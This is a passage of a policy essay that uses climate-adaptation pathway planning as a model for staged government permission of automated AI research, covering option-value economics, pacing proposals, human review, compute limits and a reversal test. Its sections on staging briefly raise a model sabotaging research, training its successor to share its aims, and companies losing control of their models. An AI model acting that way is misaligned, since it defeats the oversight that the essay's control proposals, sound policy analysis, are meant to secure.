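The programme has also kept options open, which is what the method's designers would most want. It reserves land along all the large rivers and lakes for bigger dikes, and it has begun to prepare for the storm-surge barriers to reach the end of their lives in the second half of the century. The six-year cycle also gives officials a regular occasion to say that the current plan is inadequate, without waiting for a disaster. It is still uncertain whether the cabinet will double its spending.

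In both countries, planners changed course at a scheduled review. This has worked fairly well for water, where five or six years is a short time. A review every six years would be useless for automated AI research, so a staged permission would have to rely much more on its triggers, the part of the method these two plans have tested least.

### New Zealand and the Hutt River

New Zealand has spread adaptive pathways through its national guidance on coastal planning, which is built around the method and explains how to design early signals, triggers and thresholds. The guidance suggests that councils start with rough pathways to find high-risk places, then work out detailed ones for new developments. Places including Dunedin and the Thames-Coromandel district have adopted the approach. In March 2023, practitioners and researchers held a workshop on ten years of experience with it, which Haasnoot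 and colleagues drew on for their review.

The Hutt River is the most instructive case. Planners there showed that flood protection could proceed in steps, with the larger decisions left for later. But residents wanted the large step early. They asked for managed retreat, which moves people and buildings away from the water, to give the river more room. The money was available then and might not be later, and they thought it unfair to leave people in the river's path uncertain about their homes for years.

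Neither argument shows that staging was a mistake, but both identify drawbacks that planners can easily overlook. Calculations of option value usually assume that the decision-maker will still be able to act when the time comes, which the Hutt residents doubted. They also saw that the council would gain flexibility while households lived with the uncertainty. Someone who wants strict limits on automated AI research could similarly argue that if public support for limits is strong now but may fade, postponing the hard step could mean it is never taken. But a government could also use a brief majority to lock in a permissive rule.

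People elsewhere in New Zealand also moved towards larger changes once they had seen the whole map. In an exploratory exercise on storm drains that rely on gravity, participants learned at what point the drains would stop working, then worked out a sequence of steps for leaving the area. Here the map made a drastic step look more manageable because people could see what would come before it, so a pathways exercise doesn't have to favour caution or small steps.

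### From papers to finished works

The cases so far come from rich countries with long experience of water management. To find out how typical they are, Haasnoot and colleagues collected 1,442 publications that cited at least one of three founding papers on the method. After filtering these and adding a few more, they studied 238 in depth.

Of the 238 papers, 167 contain a case study, and 68 of those involved stakeholders, such as residents or officials. Only 18 papers name indicators to monitor, and 13 set values that would trigger further action. Most of those 13 use the trigger values to generate pathways in a computer model, so the count overstates how many authorities have committed to act at a given value. A separate study of coastal adaptation, which the review cites, found such planning in 8 of the 61 regions it examined.

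Triggers were supposed to distinguish adaptive pathway planning from ad hoc revision. A plan that maps the options but sets no trigger values leaves later officials about as free to delay as they were before, although the map may still help them see which options they are losing.

According to the review, few pathways anywhere have gone all the way from plan to completed works. This is partly because the plans are young, and one that runs to 2100 could not have been finished by 2024. Haasnoot and colleagues mainly give other reasons. Most planning laws and documents are static, setting out what may be built where without allowing for rules that change with the sea level. Decision-makers are reluctant to leave developers unsure of the conditions they will operate under. Developers who want to profit soon also put pressure on the authorities that issue permits, whose politicians face re-election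 long before the expected flooding.

In a survey of thirteen Australian projects, many councils had adopted adaptive pathway planning, but it was often unclear who was responsible for the next step and what that step would mean legally and financially.

The obstacles listed in the review all have close counterparts in AI. A company planning to spend billions on computing power wants to know how it will be allowed to use it, and a government hoping to attract the investment has a reason to reassure the company. Pressure to make a provisional permission permanent would begin as soon as it was granted.

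### Plans in court, and planners who chose not to adapt

American law allows agencies to write adaptive plans for managing water, but courts have rejected such plans. Haasnoot and colleagues, summarizing work by Tariq and others, report that judges objected because the plans did not specify how the agencies would achieve what the law required. An agency cannot meet a legal duty by promising to monitor the situation and respond appropriately.

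This is a serious but perhaps not fatal problem for the method. A plan can be flexible about which measure comes next and still be exact about the objective, the trigger and the person who must act. Most published plans lack those details. The review does not report whether plans with firm trigger values fare better in court.

Planners can also choose to decide against an adaptive plan themselves. In another case from the review, Carstens and colleagues held workshops on sea-level rise using a simplified version of the method. The participants agreed on the problem and the criteria for success, looked for weaknesses and developed pathways. They learned to think in terms of vulnerability and found new ideas for coping with long-term effects, but they then used their better understanding of the uncertainty to justify a static solution.

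The people in the workshops believed that the law constrained them, had no experience with adaptive plans, and did not want to prescribe future actions that might be difficult to enforce. A planner who doubts that her successors will act on a trigger in thirty years may sensibly prefer something that works without them, even if it costs more and turns out to be larger than necessary. Staging is better than a single decision only if the later stages are credible, and the people in the workshops thought that theirs were not.

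### How much weight the record can bear

Much of the favourable evidence comes from people who developed the method. Haasnoot and Kwakkel led the 2013 paper that set out the method's ten steps, and Judy Lawrence, another author of the 2024 review, has worked on many of the New Zealand applications. The review's evidence on whether pathways have improved decisions comes mostly from its authors' experience and from planning documents. It reports that the approach gave decision-makers more confidence and helped them see choices they had overlooked. On South Australia's Eyre Peninsula, for instance, officials and residents were relieved to learn that they did not have to pay for everything at once. In New York, the authorities used flexible pathways to make near-term decisions after Hurricane Sandy.

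These reports are plausible, but they describe what people felt and understood. They don't show that fewer homes flooded or that a city spent its money better. The sample is also biased because it consists of publications that cite the founding papers. A council that tried the method, found it too complicated and went back to its old plan would seldom write an article about it. The review's less flattering findings, such as the scarcity of triggers and completed works, are easier to trust because the reviewers had no motive to exaggerate them. The Dutch auditors gave the most independent assessment of any of these plans, and it is among the harshest.

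There are no controlled comparisons either, in which similar estuaries with adaptive and fixed plans were followed for decades. We can only guess what would have happened in London without its adaptive plan, though the government would surely have revised a conventional plan too after the 2018 climate projections. The adaptive plan gave officials a list of required heights, several options that were still open and a review date, so they could change the deadlines without starting again. This was a real advantage and probably saved years of argument, but it doesn't show that adaptive plans lead to better protection.

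The hardest part of the method, making a major investment when a threshold is reached, has barely been tested because most thresholds lie decades away. London's first major deadline for raising defences is 2040, and the Dutch standard for dikes applies from 2050. Most governments can delay major works, repair walls and reserve land. It is much harder to spend £20 billion because the number of gate closures has reached a threshold, when the existing barrier still works and the benefits will go to people who are now too young to vote. British ministers may face that decision before 2030.

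## Choosing between one decision and a staged pathway

A pathway takes more work than a single decision. Somebody has to monitor the signposts, keep several options open and revisit the question every few years, while the people affected wait to learn what the outcome means for them. Planners therefore check whether a problem needs a pathway before they design one.

### When planners recommend a pathway

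Haasnoot and colleagues recommend the method for plans that meet four conditions:

- The plan's effects last for decades.
- The hazard keeps changing.
- The impact may be large, and nobody can predict it well.
- Early steps can close off later ones.

They call a pathway unsuitable if there is little uncertainty or only one option. If planners are fairly sure what is coming but need several measures, they can still use a pathways map to order them, as planners in the Philippines did.

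The choice between a single decision and a staged pathway depends on the range of options as well as the hazard. PIK, a climate research institute in Potsdam, gives the example of a coastal manager who wants less flood risk and more economic activity. If she only has to choose the height of a sea dike, PIK's guidance points to a single decision that holds up in many futures. If she can choose between flood defences, new forms of development and retreat from the coast, it points to a series of decisions, such as a pathway.

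The choice also depends on who is doing the planning. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that divided government, little habit of long-term thinking and low trust in institutions can hamper adaptive planning.

### How automated AI research measures up

AI companies replace their models within a year or two, so what a permission covers is short-lived compared with a dike, but its effects may last much longer. IFP notes that existing models can design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. Such knowledge would outlive the model that produced it. IFP also considers it possible, though speculative, that a company with a large enough lead could turn it into lasting economic power. Automated AI research therefore meets the first condition if such effects occur, and they are likely enough to plan for.

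Automated AI research easily meets the condition of continuing change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Climate planners had much slower change in mind, and the stages of a pathway for AI might last only months.

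The impact of automating AI research is uncertain in both size and timing. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple METR forecast predicts that AI will do more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. IFP thinks even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate.

Some steps in AI research create lock-in because they cannot be undone. The clearest example is publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). A government also has several options, since it can limit particular activities, degrees of autonomy or computing power.

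Automated AI research is the kind of problem that calls for a staged pathway, but the weakest point of such a pathway is the US government, which would have to run it and isn't ready yet. IFP finds that the government lacks the institutions to keep up with technical developments, advise political leaders on a response or coordinate one.

### What it is worth to wait and learn

Economists can calculate the value of keeping a decision open. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and separate work by Claude Henry the same year showed that this value can change the result of a cost-benefit analysis. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on such analysis, gives the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows what the farmland would earn but does not yet know whether the forest holds valuable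 genetic information, and it cannot restore the forest after clearing it.

In the OECD's figures, a government that commits today to keeping the forest permanently gets 320 if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it does not. If the government keeps the forest for one period and then decides, it still gets 320 if the forest proves valuable, but it can clear the forest and get 140 if it does not. If both outcomes are equally likely, committing today is worth 190 on average and waiting is worth 230.

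An ordinary analysis would compare clearing the forest now with preserving it permanently. Under the OECD's rule, clearing must also have a higher expected value than waiting, which is a harder test to pass. The quasi-option value is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better immediate commitment, whether clearing or preserving. It depends on uncertainty, an irreversible step and the chance to learn. The OECD says delay has no benefit if nothing will be learned in the meantime.

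Finance has a similar concept, the "real option". Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued in 1994 that a firm that can invest holds something like a financial option, a right to buy that it may use later or not at all. An irreversible investment uses up this option, so the firm should count the lost option as part of the investment's cost. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that Arrow and Fisher's concept measures what learning is worth to someone who has already chosen to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net value of waiting when learning is possible.

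Arrow and Fisher's original theory assumes that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. That assumption fits AI badly. Some knowledge about automated AI research will arrive that way, for example from safety research on existing models, but much of it can come only from letting AI systems do the research and watching what happens. If so, a government that permits none of this research will learn little, and a small first stage is worth something for the information alone, though it has to be safe enough to learn from.

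### A worked example

Suppose full permission for automated AI research would gain 100 if the research is safe and lose 900 if it is unsafe, and there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0, the same as refusing permission altogether.

Now suppose the government can permit a limited first stage, which gains 20 in either case. A test then indicates whether going further would be safe, and it is right 80% of the time. The government seeks the remaining gain of 80 only if the result is favourable.

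| The research is | The test indicates | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0.72 | 20 + 80 = 100 |
| safe | unsafe | 0.18 | 20 |
| unsafe | unsafe | 0.08 | 20 |
| unsafe | safe | 0.02 | 20 − 900 = −880 |

Weighted by probability, the results add up to 59.6. A government that always stopped after the first stage would get 20, so the test adds the other 39.6. In Traeger's terms, 39.6 is roughly the value of learning for a government that has held back, and 59.6 is the value of holding back rather than deciding everything at once.

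The test will often stop safe research. It gives an unfavourable result in 26% of cases, and in more than two thirds of those the research was safe. A government that adopts such a plan has to be willing to halt work that is probably harmless and to defend each halt in public.

The calculation so far assumes that the first stage does no harm. Let *s* be the probability that, if the research is unsafe, the first stage causes irreversible damage. The government then loses 900 whatever the test result. The test would otherwise have prevented this loss in 8% of all cases, so the risk reduces the plan's value by 0.08 × 900 × *s* = 72*s*, to 59.6 − 72*s*. This value reaches zero when *s* is about 0.83, and staging is then no better than full permission or refusal.

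The limit of 0.83 depends heavily on the other numbers. If the chance that the research is unsafe is 20% instead of 10%, the plan is worth 35.2 − 144*s*, which reaches zero when *s* is about 0.24. A government that is unsure whether the chance is 10% or 20% therefore can't be sure that staging is worthwhile unless it has good reason to think the first stage is reversible.

Even with a harmless first stage, staging is not always best. If the chance that the research is unsafe is below about 2%, full permission does better, because the test would mostly stop safe research. If the chance is above about 26%, the government should stop after the first stage, since even a favourable result would not justify going on. If the loss were ten times as large, these limits would fall to about 0.2% and 3.4%. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than valuing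 the forests properly. Similarly, how bad the worst outcome would be seems to matter at least as much here as how the government arranges the stages.

The test's 80% accuracy is also a guess. A test that is right less than about 56% of the time would be worse than stopping after the first stage. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who says that developers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. If the researcher is right, 80% may be too optimistic for the most dangerous failures.

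### Waiting can be irreversible too

In the example, the government loses nothing by pausing for the test. In practice, a pause causes losses, and some of them are permanent. The OECD makes this point about global warming. Some people want to postpone controls until the science is clearer, because money spent on controls cannot be recovered, but the warming that continues in the meantime may also be irreversible.

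For AI, the clearest permanent harm from a pause is lost benefits. If automated research would lead to a cure for a disease, patients who die during a pause will never receive it. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay often shrinks the benefits gradually and sometimes causes an opportunity to be lost altogether. Delay is better than acting now only if the decision will be better informed later or the action will have become more beneficial. In the worked example, if the pause reduced the remaining gain from 80 to less than 25, continuing after a favourable test would no longer be worth the risk.

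The other drawback of a pause is a lost lead. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. If a less careful rival took the same gamble while the cautious country waited, the pause would not even prevent the loss of 900.

How much of its lead over China the United States would lose by slowing AI research depends on what the lead consists of. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times as much computing power for AI, so it could run its research below full speed, keep putting AI to use and still hold its main advantage. This is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown means defeat, but it works only while the advantage in chips lasts. It also does little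 to address the concerns of people who think safety requires many years of slower progress.

### Prohibition until safety is shown

People who disagree about permission would put very different numbers into the example. Those who want a prohibition think the danger is large, the tests are poor, and it may already be too late by the first stage.

The best-known demand for a prohibition is an open letter published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both the left and the right. They want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The ban would apply to superintelligence itself, but a government could hardly enforce it without also limiting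 the automated research that might lead to it.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a more detailed proposal in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement to slow down, and he names two existing proposals for one, Plan A and Plan S. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The plan is adaptive, with a fallback and a condition for using it, but its first stage is a halt.

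Lifland's main argument is that, even with AI helping them, researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, meaning how to make it reliably do what people intend. If making the risk very small takes many years, a short pause between stages will not be enough. The American lead over China is much too short to cover those years, so he thinks an agreement is probably necessary.

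Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20%, and others at more than 90%. He argues that if engineers disagreed like that about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He also thinks security measures would be useless against a system that was rapidly improving itself. If so, a staged plan would fail in the situation it was designed for.

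In the essay that Lifland answers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a pause. He calls stopping infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise is hard to rely on without a stated test for when the company would change its mind.

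A prohibition has the same weakness in reverse, because it might never be lifted. Lifting it requires "broad scientific consensus," but experts now disagree firmly, and nobody has said how to measure consensus or who would decide that it exists. By the economists' reasoning, waiting is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime. Supporters can answer that safety research would continue, and that each month of it is worth more now that researchers have capable agents to help them. That answer is strongest if the halt leaves existing models available to safety researchers.

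The bridge comparison is persuasive about where the burden of proof should lie, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do next. Closing a bridge does not lead another country to open a more dangerous one, whereas restricting automated AI research in one country might lead another to pursue it less safely.

### Permission without special limits

Some people would let automated AI research proceed under the rules that apply to everyone and prepare society for the results. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) come close to this view from a national security standpoint in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or restrict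 its pace. Their aim is to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave decision-makers as many options as possible.

Building resilience is attractive because it doesn't depend on a forecast. A country that can withstand cyberattacks and epidemics is better off whether or not AI research speeds up, and whether or not its rivals keep an agreement. This approach also avoids the harm that limits can do, because growth and medical discoveries come sooner and nobody has to create a regulator that a few large companies or an ambitious government might later misuse. If the sceptics are right that automation will only maintain the current trend, limits would have done a great deal of harm for very little benefit.

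But resilience depends on having time to build defences. IFP calls some fields "offence-dominant", meaning defenders cannot develop and deploy protection fast enough to meet a new danger. Engineered viruses may be one example. Such fields would become harder to defend if automated research brought large jumps in capability every week. Resilience also does little about a company losing control of its own models, because the first failure would happen inside the company.

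A government without a plan might still restrict research. Nolan reports that in the two months before her article appeared in late July 2026, the Trump administration restricted some advanced models and selectively released others, with few rules and little transparency. It had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. If limits aren't set in advance, officials may improvise them after a scare, so companies that dislike regulation have a reason to prefer planned limits.

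### Conditional pacing

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI research without banning it. The idea became prominent on 28 July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of the leading AI companies. An early version listed 1,171 signatories, and Willison, a programmer and blogger, later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

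The signatories argue that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then develop faster than anyone can understand or control. They argue that society may need the option to slow development, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. The signatories therefore want the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and political tools.

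The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they do not specify a threshold, a speed limit or who would decide when to use the tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause. But others who signed, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, say companies must coordinate to slow down. In adaptive planning terms, the signatories want to keep an option open but have not agreed on when to use it.

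This vagueness helps explain the broad support. Mowshowitz, who endorses the statement, praises it for separating preparation from action, so that people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement in the industry that a slowdown might soon be necessary, and that no single company could risk starting one.

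The statement had famous signatories, but only a small share of staff at the AI companies signed it. Mowshowitz reports one count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's, and 2% of those at Google and its AI division DeepMind. Many who didn't sign may never have been asked, and senior researchers were much more likely to sign than others. The statement is good evidence that many of the people building these systems are worried, but it does not establish what most employees think.

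Critics attacked it from both sides. Soares thought it played down the danger, and objected in particular to the opening suggestion that AI could create a "dramatically better future". Others, according to Mowshowitz, saw any groundwork for an international agreement as a step towards tyranny. One of the OpenAI signatories, who has a related worry, promised to resist a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable gates", in which a series of conditional permissions would amount to a ban. A regulator could cause this unintentionally by adding a new test after each stage. Fixing the tests, and the deadlines for deciding whether they have been met, before the first stage begins would help.

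In its response to the statement, IFP defines pacing as an if-then rule. If a company crossed the threshold for a dangerous research activity, incentives would lead it to move staff and computing power to other work. That work could include serving customers, developing applications like DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, or making AI safer and society more resilient.

Research could still be much faster under this rule than it is today. IFP wants to prevent daily leaps as large as the one made by Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking skills far exceeded those of earlier models. It argues that slowing the riskiest work need not slow innovation overall, and that safety may be what makes rapid progress sustainable. A subtitle in Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", expresses a similar idea.

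Like the climate planners' thresholds, an if-then rule can win support from people with opposite forecasts. Someone who expects a fizzle can accept a strict rule for an explosion because she doesn't expect the rule to apply. Such agreements may be fragile, though, since people who accepted a threshold because it seemed remote may want to move it once it is close.

IFP does not think today's automation justifies pacing, and it does not ask governments or companies to commit to particular guidelines. Crossing a threshold would lead only to "consideration" of moving resources. This caution is sensible for a policy nobody has tried, but the approach has the same weakness as the climate plans that set no trigger values.

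### What to do before the thresholds are known

For the near term, IFP proposes five criteria for choosing policies:

- They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- They cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
- They do not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
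- They do not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

The third criterion describes what climate planners call a low-regret action, and the others rule out steps that would make it harder to decide well later. IFP lists 23 measures that it believes meet the criteria. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for evaluating AI. Others would require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. These measures would be useful on almost any forecast, and they would start to build the capable institutions whose absence makes AI a doubtful candidate for a staged pathway today.

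Some measures are less clearly low-regret. IFP wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, to lengthen the American lead and gain time. It also wants the United States and China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. The controls may strengthen the American bargaining position, but they could also make China less willing to negotiate, and so make joint guidelines less likely. A planner would want to examine that conflict before calling both measures low-regret.

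Verification, meaning ways for rivals to check what each other's chips are doing without seeing their secrets, affects the choice between the three positions more than any other measure. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people in the world work on it, by some optimistic counts. They also produced the IFP report, and they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They warn that without better verification, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing. If inspectors can't distinguish dangerous research from ordinary use of AI, they can enforce only crude limits on both, and a government that wanted to grant permission in stages may be able to offer only a ban.

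## Dividing permission into stages and testing whether each can be undone

A government that wants to permit automated AI research in stages has to decide what separates one stage from the next. It could list the tasks that AI may do, limit the computing power used for research, require people to review the work, reserve certain decisions for people, or limit how fast models improve. Each method allows some dangerous research and hinders some harmless research. Staging also depends on being able to return to an earlier stage, and ending a stage may not undo its effects.

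### Ways to divide the permission

The most precise way to divide permission is by task. Using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks, a regulator could let AI write experiment code and watch training runs but not decide which experiments to run. Most useful work would continue. But the list describes how people do research, and Epoch AI warns that AI systems may make progress in very different ways, which the list would miss. Auditors would also have to decide which task a model is doing, and the regulator would have to revise the list as the work changed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom objected that more concrete red lines have less to do with the runaway growth people fear.

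A limit on computing power applies whether people or AI systems do the research, because both need chips to run experiments. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a company that must use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The company keeps earning revenue, so it loses less money than it would under a complete halt. It could get around the limit by paying another firm to generate training data or by training on records of its customers' use, so the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither.

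A more serious weakness is that a fixed share of a growing total also grows. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), computing power doubles every six months, so a company that has to halve the share it uses for research is back to its old amount of research computing six months later.

Cutting computing power may also slow research by less than the size of the cut. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to hold AI back, assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a similar model and finds that halving research delays the end of an 18-month development period by 4.1 months. On the same assumptions, cutting research to a tenth would add about 15 months. Most of this delay would come early, according to the AI Futures Project, although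 time is worth more later, when the models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

Human review lets someone catch an error or unwanted behaviour before it gets into the next model. But a person can approve work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had risen while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Cleaner code might partly explain the drop, but the rate was far lower still for code from automated accounts, which presumably needs at least as much checking.

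A proposed remedy is the "comprehension audit", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research and the people responsible for it explain it without help from AI, much like a student defending a thesis. They must know the design thoroughly and how the code behaves, but they don't have to explain why the resulting model acts as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. If they fail, they must stop work on that piece, and on any release that depends on it, until they have fixed the problem. Repeated failures would lead to the withdrawal of earlier releases. These audits make review by sampling much more credible, though they cannot reveal a flaw hidden inside the model.

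Human review is slow. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Requiring people to review everything would therefore sacrifice much of the speed that companies want from automation.

People could instead keep a few important decisions, such as what to research and whether to train a successor. This addresses the feedback loop directly. Toner and colleagues describe putting AI fully in charge of developing more advanced AI as a core element of some of the riskiest scenarios experts consider. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, called for a rule that AI systems may not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help.

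However, a decision can pass to AI without anyone changing the rules. If an AI system proposes ten experiments and a researcher picks one, she makes the choice, but the system has determined her options. In a safety research project that IFP describes, Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses and improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23%. This was a single problem, so it is weak evidence about research judgement in general. But a manager who sees several such results will find it hard to insist on her own ideas. Reserving decisions for people has little downside while they would make those decisions anyway, but the downside becomes much larger once AI makes better decisions than they do.

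A speed limit restricts how fast models improve, whether people or AI systems do the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's later principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a series of shared limits on measured capability. A company would cross each limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

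Speed is hard to measure. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed was so uncertain that officials enforcing a limit of twice the earlier pace could not have told whether the company had exceeded it.

Slowing down also improves safety only if researchers use the extra time to make later steps safer. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a model, which accumulates each month, from the danger of moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows. Going slowly leaves the danger of each new step unchanged and adds months of exposure to existing models. In Gan's scenario, a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but its customers lose 13% of the value of its services over five years. These figures rest on forecasters' judgements and on an assumption about how productive safety research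 is, which nobody has measured.

The AI Futures Project also suggests limiting speed by letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The delay has a larger effect when models improve faster, so people who don't expect runaway growth have little reason to object. It also postpones any chance for a model to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

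The stages are best divided by how much work humans review and which decisions are reserved for them, because these determine how much people still understand and control. Limits on computing power or speed are more useful within a stage, to keep the research from moving too fast.

### A four-stage example

The following example is illustrative, and a real plan would need finer distinctions.

| Stage | What AI does | What people do |
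|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out tasks that people assign | Review the result of each task |
| 2 | Runs whole projects | Choose the projects and review samples of the work |
| 3 | Chooses research directions | Approve each training run |
| 4 | Trains its successors | Set general rules, without approving each run |

"Training run" has to include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Kaplan notes that models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things, through reinforcement learning. If a company needed approval only for pretraining, it could then use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without further approval.

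The rules must also specify how to classify a company that gives AI more autonomy in some kinds of work than in others. The safest rule is to place it in the highest stage that any substantial part of its research has reached. Otherwise it could offset a small amount of very autonomous research with a large amount of closely supervised coding.

By that rule, at least one leading company has already left stage 1. Bodkin and colleagues report Anthropic's figures showing that its models led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. "Led" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where people only supervise and approve. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described an automated development process in which people step in only for exceptions, and said that the company was moving towards one in which AI starts most of the agents. A government that wanted to begin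 with stage 1 would therefore first have to make companies scale back their automation, and would learn immediately how difficult that is.

### The reversal test

When climate planners switch measures, they pay for the new one and for abandoning or demolishing the old one. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend starting with flexible actions so that planners don't invest too much too early or lock themselves in.

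Planners for rising seas mostly transfer forwards, to stronger defences. A staged permission for AI research must also allow transfers backwards, to less automation. To check whether that is possible, the people who grant the permission can apply a reversal test before each stage begins by answering three questions:

- How long would it take to return to the previous stage?
- What would it cost?
- What would stay changed?

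A stage passes the test if the company can return to the previous one before serious harm occurs, the company can afford to do so, and society could live with any permanent changes. Whether a stage meets these conditions is a guess until someone tries going back. The AI Futures Project recommends piloting limits before governments need them, and a company could rehearse a return by working under the previous stage's rules for a week or two.

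The test has to distinguish stopping a stage from undoing its effects. Suppose AI systems at a company produce 1,000 changes to its research code each week, and the staff can review 200. In stage 1, the company can use only the 200 reviewed changes. In stage 2, it uses all 1,000, and the staff review a sample of 200. After half a year of stage 2, the company has used 20,800 changes that nobody has reviewed.

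The company can return to stage 1 in a day by blocking all unreviewed changes, which cuts its output by 80%. But the unreviewed changes it has already made are still in the code. Reviewing them would take the same staff two years, with no time for anything new. The company could instead restore its code from six months ago, but it would lose most of the work it has done since.

### Effects that outlast a stage

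Computing power is the easiest thing to take back. OpenAI more than halved the computing power for its Astra-class training within a week. But the chips remain, and companies keep buying more. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power held back under an international agreement could fuel a very fast take-off if the agreement collapsed. Gan calculates that a company that waited a year could then follow its original development path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it went back to using half, its research would run about twice as fast as planned. Whoever ends a pause therefore also needs to decide how quickly the idle chips may return to research.

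The theft or publication of model weights cannot be undone by returning to an earlier stage, because nobody can recall the copies. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a determined government. IFP recommends common security guidelines for protecting weights, to be tried out in a government facility. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the first model's answers, a method called distillation. Theft does more damage when the model is more capable, so security has to improve before each new stage.

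Methods spread too, and people can't unlearn them. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's assessment were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, so the company evidently thinks that a description alone can reveal a lot. Some safety rules would even spread methods deliberately. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their required safety research, because a company has little reason to hide capability research in work that its competitors can read. Publication would make the rule easier to enforce, but it would also make anything useful for building stronger models permanently available. The AI Futures Project recognises part of this problem and would allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design.

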